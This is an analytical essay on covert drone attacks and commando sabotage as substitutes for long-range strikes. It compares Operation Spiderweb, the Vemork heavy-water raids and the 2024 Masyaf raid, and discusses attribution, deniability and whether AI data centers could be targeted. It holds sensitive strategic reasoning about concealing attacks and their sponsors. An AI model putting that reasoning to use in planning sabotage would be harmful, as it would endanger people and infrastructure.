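# Covert Drone Attacks and Sabotage from Inside a Country as a Substitute for Long-Range Strikes

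## Why an attacker might launch from inside the target country

A state that wants to destroy something deep inside a rival's territory has usually had to use a long-range strike, an attack by a missile, aircraft or drone that starts outside the target country and flies over its defended borders. In an inside launch, the attacker instead places weapons in the target country beforehand and launches them there, close to the target. Sabotage, a much older practice, is deliberate physical damage done outside open battle by agents, commandos or recruited locals.

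Interest in these methods rose sharply in June 2025. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with more than a hundred small drones that it had smuggled into Russia. Less than two weeks later, Israel opened an air campaign against Iran partly with drones it had hidden there. Poznansky and Sand (2025), in *Spectacular Drone Strikes and the Future Sanctuary of the U.S. Homeland*, argued that both states had used short-range drones "in ways that approximated long-range strike capabilities". "Approximated" seems right, because the drones did only part of a missile's work and the attackers had to get them into the target country first.

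### What a long-range strike demands

Armies keep valuable things far from the front because distance protects them. Some of Russia's bomber bases are more than 2,000 miles from the fighting in Ukraine, according to American University's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider Web Upended Traditional Rules of War*. The continental United States has been even better protected, with an ocean on either side and friendly neighbors. Poznansky and Sand note that for a long time America's rivals had no real way to threaten it except with nuclear-armed missiles.

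The cheapest weapon for striking from a great distance is the long-range one-way attack drone, a small pilotless aircraft that flies to programmed coordinates and destroys itself on the target. The best-known type is the Iranian Shahed-136. *Iran’s Shahed-136 One-Way Attack Drone* (Reed, 2026) gives it a warhead of 40 to 90 kg, a range of 1,000 to 2,500 km, a speed of about 185 km/h and a price of $20,000 to $50,000. The Open Source Munitions Portal, a reference site on weapons, gives lower maximums of 50 kg and 2,000 km. Both the United States and China have built their own versions, according to *From Shahed to Geran*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

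Ukraine's long-range drones routinely hit refineries and factories as deep as 1,600 km inside Russia, according to the news site Euromaidan Press. Belaya, a bomber base in Siberia, is much farther away, almost 5,000 km from Kyiv according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025).

A drone flying at 185 km/h needs more than eight hours to cover 1,600 km, which gives the defender plenty of time to notice it. The British defense institute RUSI estimates that about 10% of attacking drones reach their targets after saturating or breaking through Russian air defenses, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. The attacker therefore launches about ten drones for each one that arrives. At Shahed prices, that costs between $200,000 and $500,000 per arrival, which many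 states could afford night after night. Cost alone is therefore a weak reason to smuggle weapons into a country. Better reasons are that the target is out of range, that its defenses are unusually good, or that the attacker wants to hit many targets at once before anyone can move them.

A long-range strike also usually reveals who launched it. Radar can often track the missiles or drones, and the direction they came from and the wreckage they leave are evidence of their origin. This may not matter to states already at war, but a state at peace with its target has to assume that the victim will know whom to retaliate against, which could easily deter it from attacking at all.

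### What an inside launch demands instead

Attackers who launch from inside a country typically use FPV ("first-person view") drones, which are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Each carries a warhead of a few kilograms. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, estimates that Russia made about two million of them in 2025 and Ukraine nearly three million. They are short-range weapons. The institute puts the maximum range of tactical drones, the class used around the front line, at 25 km. Some fly much farther, and *Drone Warfare in Ukraine*, published by the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor, reports a record hit at 103 km. Russia has also begun to carry FPV drones toward their targets on larger "mothership" drones, including a type with a range of 300 to 600 km. This may in time reduce the need for smuggling, at least against targets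 within a few hundred kilometers of a front.

To hit anything deeper, an attacker has to bring the drones close by other means. Once they are there, the border defenses no longer matter and the flight lasts minutes. CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots*, a commentary on the Israeli operation, emphasizes that weapons placed in advance can cut a defender's warning from hours or days to minutes. It also calls distance "largely psychological", which is too strong, because these attackers still needed a long time to overcome it. By President Zelensky's account, Spiderweb took a year and a half from start to finish, and Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, began planning its use of drones several years ahead.

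They also risked discovery. Throughout the preparation, people and goods are in hostile territory, where a customs officer or a talkative accomplice can end the operation. Poznansky and Sand compare such attacks to the most ambitious cyber operations, which need detailed intelligence and many things to go right. A complete drone with battery and warhead costs well under $3,000, according to American University, while a Tu-160 bomber costs about $250 million. That comparison leaves out eighteen months of work by an intelligence service, and few states have a service capable of it.

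The small warhead is a further limit. A Shahed carries perhaps ten or more times as much explosive as an FPV drone, and a large missile carries far more than a Shahed. Parked aircraft are fragile, so a few kilograms can be enough. For sturdier targets, Poznansky and Sand think "even minimal hardening or guidance problems may defeat such attacks".

Analysts disagree about whether an attacker can use this method twice. The American University article calls Spiderweb "a repeatable method" that others could easily copy. Poznansky and Sand argue that these operations are hard to repeat because using the method spoils it for later use. Both pieces appeared within three months of the events, before anyone could know. They are also partly discussing different cases. A different state might well copy the idea against another country that is unprepared. Ukraine has much poorer prospects of repeating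 it against Russia, whose police were reportedly checking long lines of trucks within days, and here the skeptics seem to me to have the better argument.

Special forces, small military units trained to operate in enemy territory, carried out similar attacks long before drones. Britain's Special Air Service destroyed an estimated 367 enemy aircraft in North Africa during the Second World War, using jeep raids and delayed-action explosives. Small Wars Journal's *Hybrid Autonomy Sabotage* compares Spiderweb with a British commando raid on a German airfield in 1942. Drones extended the attackers' reach and meant they didn't have to be on the airfield during the attack, but the operation still needed almost as much secrecy, deception and heavy logistics. The wartime raiders had the advantage of being able to attack repeatedly.

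### Hiding the operation and hiding the sponsor

People use "covert" loosely for anything secret, but American officials distinguish it from "clandestine." *Covert Action as an Intelligence Subcomponent of the Information Instrument* (Pasquale and Johnson, 2019) explains that covert activity conceals the actor, while clandestine activity conceals the action.

An inside launch has to be clandestine, or hidden from the target, until the moment of attack, but it need not be covert, which would mean hiding who was behind it. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) lists the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 among historic covert actions. Cuba could see the landing, but Washington meant to hide its own part in it. Ukraine's eighteen months of smuggling were clandestine because the plan depended on Russia not noticing, yet Ukrainian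 intelligence readily described the operation once the drones had struck.

Deniability is an attacker's ability to avoid being held responsible, either because nobody knows who it is or because nobody can or will prove its role. Russia had only weak deniability when it intervened in Ukraine in 2014, since few outsiders believed its denial. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, call this "implausible deniability" and argue that it is common. In their account, the victim often knows who did it, and the attacker may want it to know, since a threat can't coerce a government that doesn't know who is making it. The attacker still refuses to acknowledge its role, which leaves both governments some room to avoid a larger fight.

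Whether an attacker can hide its role also depends on luck. Pasquale and Johnson think the United States might have concealed its role in the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden if one of the helicopters had not crashed in his compound.

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack well enough to support a response. On August 4, 2026, a drone carrying explosives came down near a Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig/Halle Airport but failed to detonate. Four weeks later, the German government blamed Russia. The interior minister cited the drone's components, explosives and detonator, which investigators recognized from other Russian operations, and intelligence on the people involved (ABC News, *Germany blames Russia for last month's attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport*, 2026). Germany closed a Russian consulate and ended the lease of a Russian cultural center. President Putin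 accused Berlin of falsifying the evidence (Höller, *German government blames Russia for Leipzig airport drone attack with explosives*, 2026).

The proof required depends on what it is for. In ComplexDiscovery's *Germany names Russia for the Leipzig drone*, one lawyer thought diplomatic measures require "sufficient probability", a much looser standard than a criminal court's. International law also does not oblige a government to publish its evidence, according to CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research center that studies the law of cyber operations. CEPA's *Wake Up NATO, It's Sabotage* suggests that European authorities have sometimes avoided pointing to Russia, even with reasonable evidence, because they feared escalation. If so, deniability depends partly on whether the victim is willing to accuse the attacker, and not only on how well the attacker hides its role.

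Discovery risk is the chance that the defender finds covert preparations before the attacker uses them. Pasquale and Johnson cite press accounts of a revolt that the Iraqi exile Ahmed Chalabi planned against Saddam Hussein in March 1995. The plot leaked, and a CIA officer urged Chalabi to call it off because of the leak and because the United States would not support him. Chalabi launched the revolt anyway, and Iraqi forces killed many of his men.

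The risk of discovery grows with time, so a slow, careful preparation is not necessarily safe. If the chance of discovery is *p* every month, the chance of lasting *n* months undiscovered is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 3%, a six-month preparation has a 17% chance of discovery and an eighteen-month preparation has a 42% chance. The 3% is invented for illustration, and the real risk surely jumps when goods cross a border or new people join.

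### Five questions for every case

Small Wars Journal scores operations on eight factors, including logistics, coordination, intelligence and exposure. These mostly measure how hard an attack was to mount. Results are more useful for judging whether one method can replace another.

1. Did the attack reach the target? A long-range strike may fail in the air, and an inside launch may fail at a border post a year earlier.
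2. How much did it destroy, and for how long? The attacker's own count on the day is a poor guide, and damage that the victim repairs in a month differs greatly from damage it can never make good.
3. Could the attacker repeat it? An air force can usually return the next night.
4. How likely was discovery? This is the hardest to answer, because successes become famous while many failures stay in police files. Cormac and Aldrich make a related point, that some covert actions have never surfaced at all.
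5. Who got the blame, and what followed? The answer might be war, sanctions, a closed consulate or nothing.

Using more drones would do more damage, but the attacker would also have more people and freight to hide. Waiting for the perfect moment to strike gives the target country more time to discover the operation.

### Why AI data centers come into it

A large AI data center costs billions of dollars and houses thousands of specialized chips that supply compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. It cannot move, and anyone with commercial satellite images can find it. But it often stands deep inside a country, where a rival without long-range weapons has no obvious way to attack it.

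Chatham House similarly complained that NATO members' military bases and ports have expensive assets sitting in the open, concentrated in a few spots. It added that civilian sites such as airports and power plants have few if any protections against drones. Data centers have already been targets, with drones attacking sites belonging to Amazon and the Russian company Yandex in 2026.

Still, a data center is a very different target from a parked bomber. It is a very large building, and a weapon carrying a few kilograms of explosive may damage only a small part of it. An attacker hoping to hold back a rival's AI program would also need to cause lasting damage or be able to strike again, and an inside launch looks weakest on those points.

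## Commando raids on protected plants in Norway and Syria

Soldiers can place far more explosive inside a building than a small drone can carry. For this reason, governments that doubted their bombers could destroy a target have sometimes sent soldiers. Norwegian commandos under British command raided the Vemork heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1943, and Israeli commandos raided an underground missile plant near Masyaf in Syria in 2024. In both cases the attacker's side also bombed the area, which allows a fairly direct comparison of raids and bombing.

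### Four attacks on Vemork

Vemork was a hydrogen plant in a steep valley near the Norwegian town of Rjukan. It also produced heavy water, in which deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, replaces the ordinary form. German physicists wanted heavy water for a nuclear reactor, and Germany gained control of the plant when it invaded Norway in 1940.

In 1942 British planners considered bombing the plant at night. They rejected the idea because crews would have trouble finding it and would probably kill many Norwegians. They decided instead to land army engineers by glider in Operation Freshman.

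Four Norwegians parachuted in on October 18, ahead of the engineers, to find a landing site and guide them to the plant. One of the four, Helberg (1947), recalls in *The Vemork Action* that two earlier flights had turned back and that the plane finally dropped them in the wrong place. They spent more than two weeks hauling their equipment over a distance a good skier could cover in about a day on good snow. A local dam guard, Torstein Skinnarland, gave them food, a new radio battery and information about the plant.

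On November 19, two bombers left Scotland, each towing a glider with 17 men aboard. One bomber flew into a mountain, and both gliders crashed far from the plant. The Germans captured and killed the survivors. Only the crew of the other bomber got home. The British government's *The Hero of Telemark* puts the deaths at 41.

The Germans also found maps in one of the gliders showing that Vemork was the target. They searched every house in Rjukan, arrested Skinnarland, laid mines and put up floodlights. Helberg estimates that the German guard force at Vemork and Rjukan numbered 200 to 300 men that winter, up from about fifty in October. The four Norwegians retreated to a hut on the mountain plateau, where they lived for a while on oats and moss and waited three months for another team.

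In Operation Gunnerside, six more Norwegians parachuted in on February 16, 1943, landing about 50 km from the others just before a week-long storm. On the night of February 27, nine men went to the plant while two radio operators stayed behind. Helberg kept watch outside while a small party got into the basement, set charges and left. The explosion destroyed the heavy-water apparatus and about 500 kg of heavy water.

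Nobody died, and the raiders didn't fire a shot. An off-duty guard put his head out, shone a flashlight at the factory and went back to bed. Helberg thought the Germans may have reacted slowly because the only damage to the factory itself was some broken windows. *The Hero of Telemark* considerably overstates the damage when it credits the team with "destroying the power plant".

Sources differ on how long production stopped. *Memorial ceremony and exhibition opening on 80th anniversary*, an announcement from the Norwegian Industrial Workers' Museum at the site, says the plant was producing again just a few weeks later. *The heroes of Telemark*, a history from Hydro, the company that built the plant, says it restarted during the next six months. They may be describing different stages, such as repairing the equipment and returning to full output. British planners concluded that a second commando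 raid would be extremely difficult because the Germans had improved security so much.

The Allies then turned to bombing, although Leif Tronstad, the Norwegian scientist who had helped plan the sabotage, had warned against it. He doubted that bombs would work against such a solid concrete building, and he feared for the people living nearby. American bombers attacked on November 16, 1943. By the museum's figures, nearly 200 aircraft dropped around 1,000 bombs over Vemork and Rjukan, four of which hit the hydrogen plant. The raid killed 21 civilians and destroyed 60 kg of heavy water, about an eighth of what nine men had destroyed in February.

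Four hits in a thousand was poor even for the time, though a single building is hard to hit. Over occupied Europe in 1943, fewer than one American bomb in five landed within 1,000 feet of its aiming point, according to Canisius University. The attackers' losses were light. An official announcement printed in the Ashburton Guardian's *Targets in Norway* (1943) listed two bombers missing from that day's raids on Rjukan and on a mine at Knaben. The mission record in the American Air Museum's *VIII Bomber Command 131* lists one loss for the Knaben force, so the other bomber was probably lost on the Rjukan raid.

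The bombing of Vemork destroyed much less heavy water than the sabotage had. But the air raid, though inaccurate and bloody, led the Germans to give up on the plant and decide to move production to Germany, which the commando raid had not done. They could guard the plant against more saboteurs, but they had much less hope of keeping out more bombers. Vemork is therefore weak evidence that commandos are more effective than air power.

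The move gave the saboteurs one more chance. Knut Haukelid, who had stayed in the area after Gunnerside, recruited local helpers and hid a bomb on the railway ferry that was to carry the equipment and remaining heavy water across Lake Tinn. The ferry sank on February 20, 1944, and its wreck lies 430 meters down. Hydro's *Solemn commemoration of familiar war event* records that 14 Norwegians and four German soldiers died, out of 47 people on board.

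| Attack | Force used | Attackers lost | Others killed | Damage | Interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gliders, November 1942 | 34 men in two gliders, towed by two bombers | 41 dead, including a bomber crew | None known | None | None |
| Sabotage, February 1943 | Nine men at the plant | None | None | Heavy-water apparatus and about 500 kg of heavy water | A few weeks to six months |
| Bombing, November 1943 | 140 bombers (Hydro) to nearly 200 (the museum) | Probably one bomber | 21 civilians | Four hits on the hydrogen plant, 60 kg of heavy water | Germany gave up production at the site |
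| Ferry, February 1944 | Haukelid and a few local helpers | None | 18 | The ferry and most of its cargo | Permanent for what sank |

The Allies took fifteen months to cut off Germany's supply of heavy water from Vemork, and about eighty people died, not counting airmen lost in the bombing. The benefit may have been smaller than the Allies thought. A German reactor would have needed roughly five tonnes of heavy water, ten times what the raiders destroyed in February 1943, and most historians now think Germany was a long way from a bomb whatever happened at Vemork. The attacks kept heavy water scarce, but it is much harder to show that they prevented a weapon.

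### The underground plant near Masyaf

Israel could bomb Syria without difficulty, and its aircraft had hit facilities at Masyaf, in the northwest, several times since 2017, according to Altman, Rogoway and Trevithick (2024), in *Israeli Commando Raid In Syria Sends A Message To Iran*. Iran therefore built its new plant underground. Axios' *Israel destroyed reported Iranian underground missile factory in Syria ground raid* (2024) reported that Iran began digging into the mountain in 2018, after Israeli airstrikes had destroyed most of its missile production in Syria. The plant was meant to supply precision missiles to Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed armed group in Lebanon, and Israel expected it to produce 100 to 300 a year.

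The War Zone's *Inside Israel's Commando Raid On Iran's Underground Missile Factory In Syria* puts the plant's depth at 230 to 430 feet, or about 70 to 130 meters. Israeli intelligence discovered the work and watched it for more than five years. One of Axios' sources said the Israelis had realized an airstrike could not destroy the plant. Altman and colleagues relate that officials told the *New York Times* that Israel used ground troops partly because the site was complex and partly to recover information from it. The commandos did bring documents home.

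Even so, Israel hesitated for years. The military considered a raid at least twice but did not get approval because the risk was too high. It went ahead only on September 8, 2024, when Israel and Hezbollah had been exchanging fire for eleven months and the plant was close to full operation.

Four heavy helicopters carried 100 soldiers from Shaldag, the Israeli air force's special forces unit, and 20 from a combat rescue unit. The War Zone lists their escort as two attack helicopters, 21 fighters, 14 reconnaissance aircraft and five drones, with 30 more aircraft on standby in Israel. Including the transport helicopters, that makes 46 aircraft in the air and 76 in all, close to the "about 70" in The Jewish Press' *IDF releases details on secret commando raid on Iranian missile factory*. Warships also fired missiles, and the fighters dropped 49 munitions.

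Aircraft also did much of the fighting. About 30 Syrian soldiers guarded the site, according to The Jerusalem Post, and the opening air attack and the first Israeli troops killed around 26 of them. Shaldag then killed the rest. The commandos took most of an hour to get through the heavy doors, then placed about 300 kg of explosives inside. They were on the ground for just over two and a half hours, according to the Israeli military.

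Ynetnews' *20 minutes to impact* reports that the whole raid lasted about 20 minutes, which is hard to believe if the doors alone took more than twice that. Israel had no casualties and said it killed 30 guards and Syrian soldiers, while a war monitor cited in The Express Tribune's *Israel confirms Syria raid on missile factory in Sept* (2025) counted 27 dead.

The raid was riskier than its success suggests. Dozens of Syrian reinforcements reached the area during the operation, and Israeli aircraft and the soldiers guarding the perimeter held them off. Israeli military sources told The Jerusalem Post that hundreds more, with heavier weapons, would have arrived if the raid had lasted another hour. Israel was able to bomb the roads and keep fighter jets over Syria until its 120 soldiers had left. Without that air cover, they would have been in serious trouble.

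Nearly all the evidence about the damage comes from Israeli and other Western officials. The Israeli military reported that it had destroyed the compound. Ynetnews described the narrower aim of halting production by destroying the rare industrial mixers that make solid rocket fuel. Nobody will ever know how long Iran would have needed to recover, because Bashar al-Assad's government fell three months later and Iran lost the ally on whose land it had built the plant.

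In October 2024, Israel bombed missile production sites in Iran. According to a report that Ynetnews cites, the aircraft hit the same kind of mixers as at Masyaf, and satellite images showed damage to two buildings at a missile complex near Tehran. Tehran is several times farther from Israel than Masyaf is, so Israel probably sent commandos to Syria because of the mountain rather than the distance.

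### Who the raiders wanted blamed

At first almost everyone thought the Masyaf raid was another airstrike, partly because Israel attacked other targets that night to help give that impression. Residents filmed the helicopters without realizing what they were seeing. Syrian state media condemned the strikes as "blatant aggression", and Iran's foreign ministry also condemned them, so Israel's involvement was known even while the landing remained hidden. News of the ground raid came out within four days.

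Israel still said nothing because, according to Axios' sources, it did not want to provoke retaliation from Syria, Iran or Hezbollah. It first confirmed the raid on January 1, 2025, nearly four months later, as JNS's *IDF confirms Sept 8 raid of Iranian facility in northwest Syria* reported, and a military spokesman briefed journalists the next day. By then Assad had fallen and Hezbollah was much weaker, so Israel had less to fear from taking credit and could use the story to warn Iran.

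This is close to what Cormac and Aldrich call implausible deniability. Israel's enemies knew who had attacked them, but they didn't have to respond to an official boast about soldiers on Syrian soil. It is uncertain how much Israel's silence helped, since Hezbollah was already fighting Israel and Syria was in no condition to start a war.

The Vemork raiders wore British uniforms and left a British-issue submachine gun behind so that the Germans would blame Britain and not take revenge on the local population. Britain was already at war with Germany, so being blamed did it no harm. A state at peace with its target would want to hide its role, and a captured soldier would be much better evidence of that role than the wreckage of a drone.

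### Could commandos reach the interior of a great power?

*The Israeli Raid on Syria That Exposed the Weakness of Hardened Targets* (Spencer, 2025) suggested that the Masyaf raid may have shattered Iran's assumption that it could protect its assets by burying them. This is a reasonable view where the attacker controls the air, as Israel largely did over western Syria. Altman and colleagues also saw the raid as a message to Iran, but they expected a similar attack on a major site there to be far harder. Less than four weeks after Spencer's article appeared, the United States used heavy bombers to attack Fordow, Iran's deeply buried enrichment plant.

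The Masyaf raid is a poor model for an attacker that cannot get aircraft through a rival's defenses, because it depended on aircraft throughout. The site was only about 45 km from the Syrian coast, and the helicopters covered that distance in 18 minutes. The air defenses around it were the densest in Syria outside Damascus, but earlier Israeli strikes had disabled some of them and Syria had not repaired them.

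At the same speed, a target 1,000 km inside the United States or China would be more than six hours' flight from the coast, with no friendly fighters overhead and a much stronger army on the ground. A state that could carry out such a raid could also get bombers and missiles through. It would need commandos only to attack something bombs couldn't reach, or to bring back papers and equipment. Most large data centers stand above ground, so an attacker that only wanted to wreck one would have neither reason to send commandos.

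Vemork is more relevant to a weaker attacker. A single aircraft delivered each Norwegian party at night, and none had air cover at the plant. They caused far more destruction than their small numbers would suggest. But they had advantages that foreign agents in a great power's interior would mostly lack. They were in their own country, hiding from an occupying army that much of the population hated. Local people gave Helberg's team food, charged its batteries and passed on news of German movements. The men could also hide on a huge, nearly empty plateau and reach neutral Sweden on skis.

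In a great power at peace, by contrast, the police know the country better than the attackers do. The attackers might enter as ordinary travelers, which is easier than parachuting in, and they could learn a great deal about the target beforehand. Small Wars Journal, which includes Vemork among its historical cases, notes that open sources now give saboteurs far more information than their predecessors had. But saboteurs still need secret networks to move and store their equipment, and inside a rival great power the attacking state would have to build those networks from people it had recruited or sent in.

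Escape would also be harder. All the Gunnerside men escaped a search by thousands of German soldiers, and the Israelis had helicopters waiting. A team deep inside China or the United States would have no friendly countryside to hide in and no flight home. Its government would have to expect some of the team to be captured, which would lead to a public trial and perhaps a war. Small drones like those Ukraine used against Russia's bombers reduce this danger, but they cannot carry 300 kg of explosives into a locked building.

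An attacker would also have to plan for failure. Freshman lost 41 men, did no damage and led the Germans to post many more guards. The Allies could try again only because they were already at war and had a team hiding nearby. A peacetime attacker would probably not get a second chance after a failure like Freshman. A success like Gunnerside might gain the attacker a few months, or longer if the victim could not easily replace what it had lost. That delay was enough to justify risking nine volunteers at Vemork in the middle of a world war, but it would be much harder to justify a raid that risked starting such a war.

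## Operation Spiderweb and Russia's bombers

On June 1, 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) tried to attack five Russian air bases with small drones launched from trucks parked nearby. The farthest base it hit was Belaya, in Siberia. Ukrainian officials said all their people had left Russia before the drones took off, so nobody had to escape through hostile country as the Vemork raiders did. The only participants still there were five Russian truck drivers, who by nearly all accounts did not know what they were carrying.

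### Eighteen months of preparation

President Zelensky said the attack came eighteen months and nine days after planning began, which puts the start in late November 2023. Russian police probably had less time than that to notice the operation. According to Russian press reports, a 37-year-old man born in Ukraine opened a freight business in Chelyabinsk, an industrial city near the Ural Mountains, in October 2024 and acquired several trucks that December. If the operation was first exposed to discovery when the business opened, the exposure lasted about eight months. Assuming, purely for illustration, a 3% risk of discovery each month, the total risk would be 22% over eight months and 42% over eighteen. Some of the smuggling may have started earlier, which would put the risk between those two figures.

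*Caught in the web* (2025), an investigation by the independent Russian news site Mediazona, gives the fullest account of the people involved. Telegram channels close to the Russian security services named the owner of the trucks as Artem Timofeev. The state news agency TASS reported that he and his wife had left for Kazakhstan before the authorities put him on a wanted list. Zelensky said the operation's office was near a branch of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. *Ukraine deals blow to Russian strategic aviation*, an analysis from the Polish state research institute OSW, attributed the FSB's failure to its underestimating both Ukraine's capabilities and the threat to places so far from the front.

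Mediazona cites a report in the *Economist* that Ukraine smuggled about 150 drones and 300 explosive devices into Russia. The SBU said the attack used 117 drones. The difference is about one truckload, so the other drones may have been on the truck that never reached its base, though this is a guess. The Ukrainians hid the drones under the roofs of prefabricated wooden cabins, a common cargo on Russian roads. One trucker who had hauled similar cabins for almost eight years told Mediazona that he would have taken this load too.

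Two of the drivers, Mikhail Ryumin and Vasily Pytikov, had heard about the job at a truck stop. They spent two months repairing the company's used trucks for 50,000 roubles a month, about $600, and then set out on their first run. Both trucks broke down on the way. Ryumin phoned his boss to ask for repair money, and the boss said he was in China and would sort it out when he got back. Ryumin told his wife that the truck was a wreck and he was ready to quit. The Ukrainians had worked on the operation in secret for a year and a half, and it now depended on a few old trucks and on their drivers not quitting.

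### Five bases, two of them badly hit

At about 1 p.m. on June 1, Ryumin was dozing in his parked cab in the Ivanovo region when a loud bang woke him. He saw drones flying out of his trailer and called his wife, who told him to call the police. FSB officers arrested him. Drones were taking off from trucks near three other bases at about the same time. Near one base, truckers at a rest stop threw stones at the drones as they emerged.

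Zelensky said each drone had its own pilot. Janes, a defense intelligence company, thought the pilots may have been in Ukraine (*Operation Spiderweb*, 2025). The SBU said some drones lost contact with their pilots and finished the flight using artificial intelligence. The defense site The War Zone (TWZ) could not confirm this in *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025).

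The most important losses were at Olenya, in the Arctic near Murmansk. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* puts the base about 1,900 km from Ukraine and notes that Russia had moved many of its Tu-95MS bombers there. Russia was using these large propeller-driven aircraft to launch cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. Janes compared drone video with satellite images and concluded that the attack destroyed four Tu-95MS bombers and an An-12 cargo plane at Olenya. Drones also landed on two Tu-22M3s, a faster type of bomber with a shorter range, but the result is uncertain.

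At Belaya, the drones destroyed three Tu-95MS bombers and four Tu-22M3s. Open-source analysts had counted about fifty bombers there the day before, so Russia lost roughly one in seven of them. Some analysts add a fourth Tu-95MS, which had burn marks on June 2 but looked undamaged by June 4. Researchers cited in The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* thought Russia had either cleaned and repaired it quickly or parked another aircraft in its place.

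Ivanovo is the base for the A-50, a radar plane that directs other aircraft and watches for attackers. Ukrainian video shows drones coming down on two of them. But the radar domes on these aircraft were badly weathered and at least one plane lacked some of its engines, so TWZ thought neither may have been in service. Satellite images did not show that either was a total loss. Russia probably had nine working A-50s before the full-scale invasion, and Ukraine had since shot down two, so a working one would have been a very valuable target.

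Dyagilevo, near Ryazan, is a base where bomber crews train and bombers are repaired. A high-resolution satellite image taken the day after the attack showed no obvious damage to any aircraft, and the *Wall Street Journal* later reported that the drones had burned only grass. However, according to The Insider, the SBU's video shows drones striking several Tu-22M3s at the base. The drones may have reached the aircraft and failed to explode, or done damage too slight to see from space. Nobody has confirmed the loss of any aircraft there.

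Pytikov was driving the fifth truck to Ukrainka, in the Russian Far East, when it caught fire on a highway near the base. A video posted that day shows about ten men rushing around a smoking trailer. One of them goes inside with something red in his hand, and then there is an explosion. A friend recognized the man as Pytikov and wondered whether he was holding a fire extinguisher. Pytikov died, and the attack on Ukrainka never took place. Russia's defense ministry counted it among the "repelled" attacks.

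Ivanovo and Dyagilevo are about 700 km and 470 km from Ukraine, well within reach of its long-range drones, and Ukraine had attacked Ivanovo nine days before the operation. Every confirmed loss was at Olenya or Belaya, which are beyond those drones' usual reach. Four bases are too few to prove much, but the remote ones were plausibly the least prepared. OSW found that Russia had neglected to protect bases it thought its enemies could not reach.

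### How many aircraft Russia lost

The SBU announced that it had hit 41 aircraft, and Zelensky said on June 4 that half of them were beyond repair. The same day, two American officials gave a much lower estimate in Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). A senior NATO official gave a third estimate, reported in Meduza's *Ukraine’s ‘Spiderweb’ operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft, destroying at least 10–13* (2025). Independent analysts used satellite images and the videos that Ukraine released.

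| Who counted | Aircraft hit or damaged, including those destroyed | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| SBU and Zelensky | 41 | About 20 |
| NATO official, in Meduza | 40 | At least 10 to 13 |
| US officials, in Reuters | Up to 20 | About 10 |
| Janes, from images and video | 14, plus 8 possible | 12 |
| TWZ, mainly from images | No total | 10 or 11 bombers |
| CyberBoroshno, from video, in The Insider | 22, plus 1 possible | No total |
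| Russian government | "Several" | None |

Estimates of how many aircraft were destroyed are much closer than the headlines suggested. Nearly all those from outside the Russian and Ukrainian governments fall between 10 and 13. Even a Ukrainian security official, Andriy Kovalenko, spoke of "at least 13". Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, counted seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3s and one An-12, for a total of 12, the same as Janes. The highest count from satellite images, 15, includes both destroyed and badly damaged aircraft.

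There is more doubt about how many aircraft the drones hit without destroying them. A drone's video usually ends when the drone arrives, so viewers can see it land on a wing without knowing whether the warhead went off. Satellite images clearly show a burned-out bomber but can miss shrapnel holes that might ground an aircraft for months. Analysts who relied on video therefore tended to count more aircraft than those who relied on satellite images. The NATO official's figure of 40 is so close to Ukraine's claim that he may have relied partly on Ukrainian information, although he attributed the figure to Western intelligence.

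Russia also made its losses harder to count. By June 4 it had cleared away the remains of one of the Tu-95s at Olenya, and Ukrainian observers thought it was parking intact aircraft or decoys where the wrecks had been. Russian crews lay old tires on their bombers' wings to confuse incoming missiles, and some observers mistook the tires for scorch marks and overestimated the damage.

Both governments had reasons to skew the numbers. Ukraine wanted the attack to look as large as possible. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, insisted that the aircraft were damaged but none were destroyed, and that Russia would restore them, according to The Kyiv Independent's *'Not destroyed but damaged'* (2025). That is very hard to believe, because photographs of Olenya and Belaya show several aircraft reduced to little more than debris and a burn mark.

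Sources differ on how many of these aircraft could still fly. OSW described the bombers at Olenya as fully operational and in use against Ukraine, and those at Belaya as in varying condition. TWZ was more confident that the Belaya bombers were operational, because most of the wrecks there stood among active aircraft. The NATO official said the destroyed planes had launched more than 3,000 cruise missiles at Ukraine. If he was right, most of those planes had been flying regularly. Russia seems to have lost four working missile carriers at Olenya and up to seven more at Belaya. The two A-50s should probably not count as operational losses, and the An-12 was only a transport.

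Ukraine also claimed to have hit 34% of Russia's cruise missile carriers. By OSW's count, the confirmed damage covered twelve bombers and amounted to nearly 10% of the force's strike potential. Both percentages imply a fleet of about 120 aircraft, so they differ almost entirely because of the number of aircraft counted as hit. Malyuk, the head of the SBU, later said that the attack had also hit Tu-160s, Russia's newest and largest bombers, but Liang found no sign in images or video that any Tu-160s had been destroyed.

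Estimates of the damage in money differ even more. The SBU put it at $7 billion, or about $170 million for each of the 41 aircraft. A source told the BBC it was $2 billion, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025). Russian investigators put it at 2 billion roubles (about $25 million), a tenth of what one Tu-160 costs, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *The investigation has been completed*. Perhaps they used the book value of forty-year-old aircraft. The number of working aircraft lost is a better measure, because a price means little for a bomber that nobody makes any more.

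### Why bombers suited such small weapons

If Ukraine used 117 drones to destroy 10 to 13 aircraft, it used 9 to 12 drones per aircraft. At the claimed price of $2,000 each, the drones cost about $234,000 in total, or roughly $20,000 for each aircraft destroyed. CSIS gives a lower price of $600 to $1,000 per drone, which would reduce the total to $70,000 to $117,000.

The drones were much more effective at some bases than at others. If each truck carried about the same number, the two trucks at Olenya and Belaya launched some 50 to 60 drones, which destroyed twelve aircraft, or one for every four or five drones. No one has confirmed that drones from the other trucks destroyed anything.

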